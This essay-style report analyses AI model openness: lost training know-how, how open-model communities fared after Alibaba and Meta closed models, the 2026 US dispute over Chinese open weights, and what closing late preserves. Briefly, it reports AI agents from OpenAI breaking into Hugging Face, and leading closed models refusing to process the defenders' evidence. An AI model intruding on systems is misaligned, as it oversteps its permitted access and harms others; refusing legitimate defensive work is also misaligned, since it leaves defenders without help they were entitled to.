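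Some of their witnesses also had a motive to argue that only experienced experts could look after the weapons. They were designers whose jobs were at risk, and their laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests.

Other countries' nuclear weapons programmes suggest that missing know-how can slow a project but can also be recreated. By MacKenzie's dates, the first test came about three years after the programme began in the United States, four in the Soviet Union, five in Britain and France, and nine or ten in China and India. No later programme was faster than the American one, even though the later countries could read far more about the subject. But money and access to uranium or plutonium also explain some of the delay, and each country's first test seems to have succeeded, so each had recreated the missing skills by then.

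Dennis reaches a similar conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", which makes a weapons programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. He also explains how equipment can replace skill. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies later built the method into a machine, and laboratories now need only someone trained to operate it.

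Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that tacit knowledge can erode but treats it as one part of a system that also includes factories, institutions and political support. The more of the system a state dismantles, the longer rebuilding would take. Even so, Ritchie thinks a disarmed state would probably succeed in rearming if it made this a national priority, whatever the time and cost.

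### How much of this applies to AI

Copying a bomb is difficult partly because no two physical parts are identical. Production plants had to ask weapons designers whether a nick or scratch on a component mattered, and Livermore handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Copies of programs and weights, however, are exact. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it and train it further without knowing how Moonshot made it, although that won't teach them how to build its successor from scratch.

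Training code depends on particular chips and on other software that changes every few months, so code from 2026 may need repairs before it runs on the machines of 2036. But repairing old code is a common skill, and a programmer can see within minutes whether the repair worked.

Model builders also get more practice than bomb designers. Only a few of a weapons laboratory's ideas ever reached a full test, and none have since the United States stopped testing. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, describes how they try to train new scientists to maintain weapons they cannot test (Gusterson 2005). Anyone with a little money can train a small language model. Karpathy's cheap reproduction of GPT-2 lets a student practise something that only a handful of organisations could do in 2019.

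However, people can't learn everything about training large models by training small ones. A student who uses eight chips for an afternoon will hardly ever see a chip fail, while Meta's Llama training job stopped more than eight times a day. Few organisations run jobs of that size. If governments banned very large training runs for a decade, those organisations would be much like Gusterson's weapons laboratories, relying on small experiments and old records to predict how a large system would behave.

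AI probably has more people with the relevant skill, though. DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 197 contributors, 148 of them in research and engineering, about three times the estimated number of good American bomb designers. Some would be easier to replace than others, and DeepSeek named only 18 core contributors to R1. But several companies in at least two countries have similar teams, and many of their members could train others.

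### Can AI systems replace experience?

AI systems now write much of the code used to build other AI systems, so they might supply some of the skill that a new group lacks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

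The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. But more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Both companies measured their own commercial systems, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The figures also come from organisations whose staff already know how to train frontier models. A group that has never run a large training job might get much less from the same system, since it would not know which suggestions to reject.

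AI systems are probably better substitutes for programming skill than for judgement about very large training runs, because they learn mostly from text and developers publish little about what goes wrong in such runs. This could change if developers train models on their own engineers' work, as Cursor did in part with Composer 2. A model trained on the logs of large training runs would hold some of the engineers' tacit knowledge in its weights. If the developer released those weights, or a follower distilled the model and released its own, that knowledge would be as hard to withdraw as any other released file.

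### What would fade if large-scale training stopped

The table gives a judgement, based on the evidence above, of how much know-how would survive if every developer stopped large training runs for ten years while smaller runs continued.

| Know-how | What preserves it | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods and code | Papers and public programs | Nearly all remains, but the code needs adapting to new chips |
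| Running and adapting released models | Weights, free tools and many users | All remains, because it needs no large runs |
| Choosing and cleaning training data | Staff, private programs and some papers | Much remains, because small experiments exercise the same skill |
| Which ideas failed | Staff memory and internal records | Much is gone, though part of it would be out of date anyway |
| Keeping a very large job stable | Staff, private software and a few public logs | Fades most, particularly if the chips have changed |

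A ten-year stop would be much shorter than MacKenzie and Spinardi's two generations, so most of the engineers would still be alive and could teach others. The stop would also have to include every developer for the know-how to be lost. If one developer only stops sharing its work, its engineers keep using their skills and take them along when they leave, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and other followers keep training their own large models.

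A group that started again after a worldwide stop could expect to waste money on failed early runs, as happened with Fogbank. But it would know that the task was possible and roughly how much computation it had taken. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 by a hedge fund that already had its own chips, and it released V3 in December 2024. Lost experience would therefore probably delay a well-funded group with access to the published methods by a year or two.

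## What happens to an open community when its sponsor closes?

Developers who build on an open-weight model don't lose it when its maker stops releasing new ones. Alibaba and Meta kept their strongest models closed after building the two largest followings for open models, and very large numbers of people kept using the old weights. Those who wanted something stronger moved to another company's open models. But open communities have so far adapted models that somebody else paid for, so they can survive the loss of one sponsor more easily than the loss of all of them.

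### What an open community consists of

Derivative models are the easiest part of an open community to count, because people who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts these labels for about 1,500 open language models. It excludes copies merely converted to run on a personal computer, and it misses derivatives that a company keeps to itself, such as Cursor's Composer 2.

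Most uploaded models have few users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes an August 2026 report by Hugging Face, reports that 1.5 percent of the site's repositories account for 99.2 percent of its downloads.

A community also has its own tools and specialists. llama.cpp began as a way to run LLaMA and now runs many other model families. Unsloth, an account on Hugging Face, publishes versions of new models that are compressed or prepared for further training. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's report as ranking Unsloth third among the sources of derivative models. These tools make it easy to switch from one model family to another.

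Business use is harder to count than uploads. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that, in a congressional investigation, Airbnb said it used Alibaba's models in customer support and DoorDash said it had approved several Chinese model families. Thorbecke cites a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimates that about 80 percent of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open models have chosen Chinese ones.

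Most developers do not rely on open models alone. In the survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, so at least half used both.

Download counts only roughly measure how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automatic test that fetches a model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that saves one copy and serves a million customers from it adds one.

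### Alibaba and Qwen

From 2023, Alibaba published its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. It first held back a major model in September 2025, when it offered Qwen3-Max only as a paid service. By January, Qwen had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face, and developers had made about 113,000 derivatives. At the start of April 2026, Alibaba launched three more closed models within three days, as Jordamøn (2026) reports in *The open-source runway*.

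The withdrawal was partial. Alibaba promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes", and in February it had released the open Qwen3.5 family, whose largest member has 397 billion weights. In October ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) listed a Qwen3.8 model with its size, 2.4 trillion weights, in its name, beside one called Qwen 3.8 Max. The smaller open Qwen models are also named by size, so Alibaba may have resumed very large open releases, but the listing alone doesn't establish this.

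Developers kept adapting Qwen after the April closures. According to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives by August and had gained 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of the year. If Jordamøn's figure of 113,000 dates from January, as his download figure does, the rise of about 38,000 fits that rate.

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen and more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) describes the 3 billion as the total for the previous six months, and CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, as the total to date across all platforms. CCPIT also gives Hugging Face's figure for 2026, about 2.045 billion, which is a better basis for comparing Qwen with its rivals. Google's models had 418 million downloads on the same site and Meta's had 227 million.

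Much of this use is of old models. In Lambert and Brand's snapshot of 23 May 2026, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights had 175 million downloads, more than any other text-only model in its size class. Alibaba had released the Qwen2.5 family in September 2024 and replaced it twice since. Models this small were never near the frontier, and people choose them because they are cheap to run, so these users are hardly affected when a company closes its most capable models.

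People who make video were worse off. Alibaba had published the weights of its Wan 2.1 and 2.2 video models, which together passed 30 million downloads, but from version 2.5 on it sold access only. More than 100 developers backed a request on GitHub for the 2.5 weights, but Alibaba had not released them by April 2026. According to Jordamøn, people on Civitai still mostly share compressed or further-trained versions of the older models. Moving elsewhere was also difficult, because two of the strongest rival Chinese video models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, are closed too (ChinaTalk, *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*).

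### Meta and Llama

Meta released its last major Llama models, the Llama 4 series, in April 2025. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

The Llama users who could switch models most easily had left well before Meta closed. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose, gave Lambert and Brand figures on how much text each developer's open models handled. Meta's share of that text fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, eight months before Muse Spark. OpenRouter reports only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them. By then customers had better open models to choose from, and switching models on OpenRouter usually takes one line of code.

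Llama downloads held up much better. The total rose from about 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, with hardly any new releases. Meta's models had 227 million downloads from the start of 2026 into August, or about 30 million a month, so the closure in April did not cause a collapse. One Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, published in July 2024, had 152 million downloads by 23 May 2026, the most in its size class. People who have trained a derivative of a model or written software around it have a reason to keep using it as long as it does the job.

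Lambert and Brand's figures show where people who make derivatives went:

| Developer | Highest monthly share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 | Total downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | 4% at most | 124 million (January 2026) |
| Meta's Llama | 44% (August 2024) | 11% | 476 million (March 2026) |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 69% (February 2026) | 69% | 942 million (March 2026) |

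Lambert and Brand's Qwen total is lower than Jordamøn's because they count only selected language models and filter out suspicious spikes in the older data.

The lead in open models passed from Mistral to Meta and then to Alibaba while all three were still publishing weights. Mistral and Meta each lost it because developers preferred another company's newer models. A sponsor has to keep releasing new models to hold the lead, so its old releases will not preserve that lead after it closes.

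It is too early to say how many people Muse Glimmer will bring back, since Hugging Face published its count four days after Meta released the model. OpenAI's return is a more useful precedent. In 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and by spring 2026 a handful of them were downloaded more each month than all of Mistral's releases combined. Six months after release, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age. Six years without open releases had done little to deter these users.

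### Who filled the gap

Chinese companies took most of the business that Meta lost. DeepSeek handled up to 75.6 percent of the open-model text on OpenRouter in June 2025. By January 2026 its share had fallen to 31.1 percent, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2 percent with a month-old model. Chinese developers' combined share had risen from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in 14 months.

Moonshot and Z.ai gained ground with very large models, the class in which Alibaba was holding back. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads by 23 May 2026, and one version of Z.ai's GLM-5 had 7.9 million. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model had 3.8 million. Mozilla found that by August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were open, and seven of those eight came from China.

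These replacements are not firmly committed to openness either. Z.ai launched GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model in the same spring that Alibaba closed three of its own, then published GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot's licence for K3 allows anyone to download and modify the model, but companies with high revenue need a separate agreement to resell access to it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. A sponsor can therefore tighten its terms with each new release without closing its models.

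### Can a community train its own base model?

Volunteers can afford to adapt a model, but training one from scratch near the frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes. Only one of the 70, EleutherAI's Pythia-160m, comes from a group that started as volunteers. It has about 160 million weights, and K3 has about 17,500 times as many.

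Publicly minded organisations have trained larger models with outside funding. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the training data of its Olmo models. The Olmo models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, about a tenth of Qwen's total for February alone. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything. These projects show that openness does not require a company, but they still need a sponsor, and neither has produced a model near the frontier.

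A community cannot simply repeat a company's work. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it checked came with the description of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

New base models therefore depend on organisations that can recover the cost elsewhere. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also buy cloud computing for larger jobs. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released an open model with 501 billion weights in October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Nvidia may be a more dependable sponsor than Alibaba, because it profits whichever model people run and doesn't need to charge for one.

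Alibaba's reasons for releasing open models changed when it set a target of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue and began to reserve its best models for paying customers. ChinaTalk thinks most Chinese developers face the same pressure to earn money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, against about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, and ChinaTalk would be very surprised if the Chinese state spent billions on open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, argues nearly the opposite, that state funds and subsidised computing are keeping the leading Chinese developers going through heavy losses. The committee wants Congress to treat these models as an instrument of the Chinese state, so it has a reason to stress the subsidies. If ChinaTalk is right, the supply of open models is less secure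 than the many recent releases suggest.

Beijing could also reduce the supply by law. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the strongest models. The proposal would cover any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. Only four Chinese models, including K3, have passed the 2-trillion-weight threshold. The ministries exempted technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk says gives companies an incentive to rush out releases before the rule is final.

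If Beijing refused the licences, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek might all stop publishing their best weights at about the same time. Their users would then have no Chinese company to move to and would depend on American and European developers that have recently had much less success with open models.

### The American dispute of July and August 2026

Because Chinese companies had filled the gap, many American businesses came to rely on models that their government regarded as a threat. This conflict became public because of K3's near-frontier scores, after Moonshot launched the model on 16 July. The Trump administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The Decoder's summary of New York Times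 reporting. On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

That same day nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to cut them off from Chinese open-weight models. Larger companies followed on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft organised. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults in open models that a closed developer might miss or hide. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for more computing and shared data.

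An incident at Hugging Face had just supported the defenders' argument. While the company was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, the leading closed American models refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead, ComplexDiscovery reports.

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the open-weights letter at first. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and Amazon signed later. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Most had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, Microsoft sells access to open models through its cloud, and DoorDash uses Chinese models. Runway,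 which had deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face two years earlier, also signed.

Anthropic's critics included David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition" (quoted in Axios, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic statement on 27 July. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression, a danger that exists whether or not that government publishes the weights. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models in cyberattacks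 or biological attacks, and thinks open weights may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

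The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That report and Amodei's statement could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. He denied seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category, which does not rule out penalties against particular companies accused of distillation. Moonshot is one of those companies, so penalties could make its open models harder for Americans to use even without a ban. Compulsory testing could also keep an open model off the market if testers decided its safeguards were too easy to remove. Anthropic's competitors had reason to worry, even if Sacks was wrong about its motive.

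The administration backed off "for now", in The Decoder's words, and turned to making American models more competitive. In August it told American developers that its new voluntary safety tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung, 2026). Tech Brew suggests that testing safeguards any user can remove would achieve little, and that the exemption might encourage American companies to publish weights.

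Bostrom had worried that openness might become a norm that a field cannot easily abandon. In this dispute, the main defenders of openness were companies that had built products on open weights and would lose money without them. They had influence over the government, but they could not have made Alibaba publish Qwen3-Max, and more than 100 developers asked for Wan 2.5 without success. A developer that wants to close its own future models faces complaints and lost customers, but not the organised opposition that a government meets when it wants to close everyone's.

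### What Congress has done since

Members of Congress have mostly pursued narrower measures than those the White House dropped. They drafted sanctions for distillation in April, before the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Its sponsor's office says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and publish risk assessments of models from hostile countries (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

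A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models could affect only future releases.

Two other proposals concern what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would do something similar for the Defense Department, naming Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and six other companies. It would also cover derivative models, defined as those whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model, including through distillation.

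That definition would be hard to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Users of Composer 2 revealed that it was built on Kimi. Distillation may leave even less evidence, because the student model can have a different design from the teacher.

The committee's report, published on 20 November after a seven-month investigation, makes 12 recommendations. One is an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, so that buyers could see what they depend on. The committee also wants Chinese models out of federal systems and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. It compares them with the cheap Huawei telephone equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. Unlike telephone companies, which know where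 their equipment is, many businesses may not know which model is inside the software they bought. According to Yeni Şafak, the committee did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak at the companies it examined.

A general ban would face legal obstacles as well as opposition from business. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks banning models freely available online could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He suggests using procurement rules and publishing security findings instead.

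A Commerce Department rule of 16 November restricts remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If the rule works, Chinese companies will find it harder to train the next open models, but Americans will still be free to use the present ones. None of the procurement bans or the committee's recommendations had become law when the committee reported.

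## What does a developer still gain by closing late?

A developer that stops publishing can't take back what it has already released, but it can keep to itself whatever it discovers or builds afterwards. It can monitor, repair and withdraw its later models, and it gains a lead of some months over its followers. That is long enough to test a new system and fix many of the faults that testing reveals, but probably too short for the six months of safety work that Bostrom imagined, and far too short for defences that take years to build.

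### The stock and the flow

Closing slows the release of new papers, code and weights, but those already public remain available. How much a developer can still protect by closing late therefore depends on whether the most important discoveries have already been made.

Nuclear physicists faced this question in 1939. Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, lists what they published and what they held back. The discoveries of December 1938 to March 1939 all appeared in print, some after a short delay. They showed that neutrons can split uranium, that each split releases two or three more neutrons, and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that splits. Anyone who read the journals could see that a chain reaction might be possible.

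Most of the steps from there to a bomb came later, and their discoverers withheld them. In spring 1940, scientists in the United States found that carbon would work as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down, and that a reactor could make plutonium. Others in Britain worked out that it was feasible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The plutonium result led to the Nagasaki bomb, and the uranium-235 result led to the Hiroshima bomb.

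Secrecy about carbon may have kept Germany from building a reactor. Later in 1940, German scientists wrongly measured carbon as absorbing too many neutrons. They had no American figure to check against, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and concludes that late secrecy "may be far better than never". Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, attribute Germany's failure mainly to wrong priorities and poor organisation. If they are right, the carbon figure would have mattered less.

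### Were the decisive AI methods still to come?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, used the carbon story to argue that AI laboratories should start keeping secrets. He expected the key breakthroughs for AGI within the next 12 to 24 months, so in his view the methods already public in 2024 did not include them. He thought secret methods could give American laboratories the equivalent of 10 or 100 times as much computing power unless they leaked, which he expected to happen promptly.

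Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026. The best candidate for the kind of breakthrough he meant is the training behind OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI previewed three months after his essay. OpenAI kept the method secret, but DeepSeek published a comparable one 130 days after the preview. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek got OpenAI's method from a leak. The security measures Aschenbrenner proposed, such as vetting staff and disconnecting data centres from outside networks, can prevent theft but not independent discovery. He could reply that outsiders haven't heard of the closed laboratories' most valuable methods since then, and outsiders can't rule that out.

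He had a reasonable answer to the claim that secrets always leak. By his account, thousands of people in the laboratories had access to the most important methods, but probably only dozens needed to know how to implement any one of them. Quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

This kind of secrecy also slows the laboratory's own research. Aschenbrenner discusses a slowdown of 10 percent. He thinks the country would still gain from the secrecy, but that a single company would be reluctant to accept the slowdown while its competitors worked at full speed. A laboratory working 10 percent more slowly loses a little over a month of progress a year, so it ends up worse off unless secrecy adds more than that to its lead.

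### What OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 delayed

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving the model's size and design, computation, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report. Sutskever, who had proposed in 2016 that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, so the best-known case of closing late was not mainly a safety measure.

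Rivals took about a year to catch up with GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Both companies reported beating GPT-4 on most of the tests they listed. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 came sixteen months after GPT-4's release.

OpenAI's silence may not explain this delay, because its previous model, GPT-3, took even longer to match. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020, including its size of 175 billion weights and the mixture of text it learned from, and withheld only the weights and the training code. Meta's OPT-175B, built to match GPT-3, came out 23 months later. Of the two other withheld models described earlier, GPT-2 took about six months to match although its method was public, and o1 took about four although its method was secret.

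In these four cases, how fast followers caught up seems to have depended more on how much a comparable model cost, and how many companies were willing to pay that much, than on whether the leader had published its methods. Four cases cannot prove that disclosure makes no difference, particularly as companies spent far more on language models after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022.

Much of what other developers needed to match GPT-4 was already public. The Transformer design was published in 2017. In 2020, OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with size, and in 2022 DeepMind showed how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama-3-405B, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It then published the model's size, computation and training method, the kind of information OpenAI had not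 published for GPT-4.

By its own account, OpenAI spent more than six months after training GPT-4 on making the model safer, and consulted more than 50 outside experts. It had time for this because nobody else had an equivalent model and it had not yet announced its own. It published the GPT-4 report, without the methods, only after those months, so withholding the methods can only have protected its later lead.

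### A six-month job and a four-month lead

Bostrom chose six months as an illustration. He is concerned that part of the mechanism for controlling an advanced AI might be impossible to design until the rest of the system works. The developer would then have to stop making the system more capable while it built and tested the missing part. It could do so safely only if its lead over competitors was longer than the time this took.

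Recent estimates of the pace of progress show what happens if the lead is shorter. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete doubles every D months, that the leader is L months ahead, and that it pauses for P months while the follower carries on. When the pause ends, the follower's models can complete tasks

2^((P − L) / D)

times as long as the leader's. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that task length was doubling roughly every four months. The table uses that rate and a six-month pause.

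| Leader's lead | Follower's task length when the pause begins | Follower's task length when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% of the leader's | 200% |
| 4 months | 50% | 141% |
| 6 months | 35% | 100% |
| 12 months | 13% | 35% |

If the leader is four months ahead, close to Epoch AI's average for early 2026, it falls behind two months before it finishes. If it is six months ahead, Epoch AI's stricter figure, it finishes just as the follower catches up.

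Slowing down doesn't give the leader more time for safety work than stopping does. If the leader puts half its effort into safety, it loses half a month of its lead every month. A four-month lead then lasts eight months, in which the leader completes four months' worth of safety work, the same amount as if it had stopped for four months and worked only on safety.

Some safety methods would reduce performance as well as take time. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. At the growth rates used earlier, computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to sixfold, so a developer's effective computing power grows 15- to 30-fold a year. A four-month lead therefore multiplies it by about 2.5 to 3. The leader could adopt a safety method that reduced its effective computing power by that factor and still match its rivals. To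 make up for a hundredfold slowdown, it would need a lead of 16 to 20 months. This calculation is crude because it treats a system that runs slowly as if its developer had a smaller training budget.

Aschenbrenner reached a similar view without a formula. He thought a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin for safety, including perhaps an extra six months of research on keeping AI under control. He thought a lead of one or two months would leave no such margin.

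The relevant lead may be longer than the published lags, which leave out the time before release and any model that the developer never offers to customers. But the nearest competitor may be another closed developer only weeks behind, and keeping weights and methods secret from the public doesn't protect the leader from a company that already has comparable ones.

Four months is enough time for shorter jobs. AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, and the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days. If an AI finds flaws in widely used software, its developer can tell the software's makers, who may be able to fix many of them before an open model finds them. The developer can also shorten the work at the end by first doing everything that doesn't depend on the finished system.

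A four-month delay achieves very little against dangers that take years to prepare for, such as Amodei's example of a virus that an attacker could turn into a weapon long before anyone had a vaccine. The delay applies to each new capability, but the delays do not accumulate. If building a defence takes three years, the defenders are still unprepared when the open model arrives.

### Control over later models

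Closing also gives a developer control over its models that does not depend on being ahead. Ben Brooks, who opposes keeping open models behind the frontier, concedes in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that a closed developer can monitor customers for malicious use, filter their requests and the model's answers, stop people from training the safeguards away, and suspend users such as the Chinese military. He accepts that these controls measurably reduce several kinds of risk at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that open models may be impossible to withdraw.

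Monitoring also shows the developer what people are trying to do. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, Amodei says AI laboratories know from their usage data that people are already attempting cyber and biological attacks with closed models. The developer can use this information to improve its filters for every customer at once. It can also offer a risky capability to a few vetted users before widening access, or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours.

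These powers protect the public less once an open model can do what the closed one does, because someone Anthropic bans can download a rival's weights. They remain useful against accidents and faults, which affect ordinary customers who aren't trying to evade the developer. They also make casual misuse harder, since most people use whichever service is convenient.

A developer can keep these powers by withholding only its weights while still publishing its research, as Cursor did with Composer 2. It must also prevent theft. A security expert quoted by Aschenbrenner thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if that were its top priority. The expert thought that keeping the risk below 10 percent would more or less require a government project.

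### Why chips can preserve a lead when methods are public

Anyone can read a published method, but only people with enough chips can use it at full scale. At the growth rates above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need eight to ten months to match the leader's current model, even if the leader kept none of its methods secret.

Chips matter after training too. Anyone can download K3, but a company with a thousand times as many chips as another can run far more copies at once, and could use them for research or defence. Aschenbrenner expects companies to own many more chips for running models than for training them, and to use those chips for automated AI research.

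Governments can also restrict chips after a method has become public, because chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. His critics, according to The Decoder, reply that cutting off American sales would mainly help China's chip industry grow.

There are good reasons not to rely on chips alone. Bostrom pointed out that computing power is spread across many countries and anyone with money can buy it. He thought a small group was more likely to get far ahead through an algorithmic breakthrough than by owning most of the world's computers. Aschenbrenner feared that China could build more data centres than the United States and so win the race if both sides had the same methods.

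DeepSeek has shown that better methods can make up for fewer chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, while Meta had used about 16,000 stronger ones for Llama-3-405B. V3 came out five months after Meta's model and beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. A lead in chips is therefore safest when the leader also has methods its rivals lack.

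### What closing costs everyone else

Brooks has two main objections to closing at the frontier. He objects first that it concentrates power. If the best models are available only as services, every business and researcher depends on a few companies and cannot properly inspect, adapt or control what they use. He calls this "digital feudalism", in which people have to "rent their digital plows". His other objection is that outsiders lose the chance to find faults. With the weights, an auditor can look for hidden failures before a hospital or bank adopts a model. A user who runs the model locally also doesn't have to trust a company's promise to keep data private.

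He wants governments to permit powerful open models unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. In August 2025 he could argue that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, but that argument has weakened since K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. He is still right that software makers, banks and suppliers of dangerous materials can also prevent harm. In AI Frontiers, he proposes that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document a release decision that accounts for foreseeable risks.

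Bostrom suspected that safety work suffers more than other work when outsiders cannot take part. A developer soon finds out if its AI can't do a task, but it can believe for a long time that an unsafe AI is safe. After closing, a developer can still involve outsiders by publishing its safety methods and test results and giving selected researchers access. However, it chooses the researchers and may leave out its harshest critics.

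According to an older argument about military research, secrecy is more useful as a temporary measure than as a habit. A project that has recently closed gets the benefits of secrecy at once, while its staff are still used to open criticism. Over the years, managers may start to settle technical disputes by rank and hide their mistakes. If this is right, closing late harms a developer less than being closed from the start. However, intelligence agencies and defence companies have operated in secret for decades without clearly getting worse at their work.

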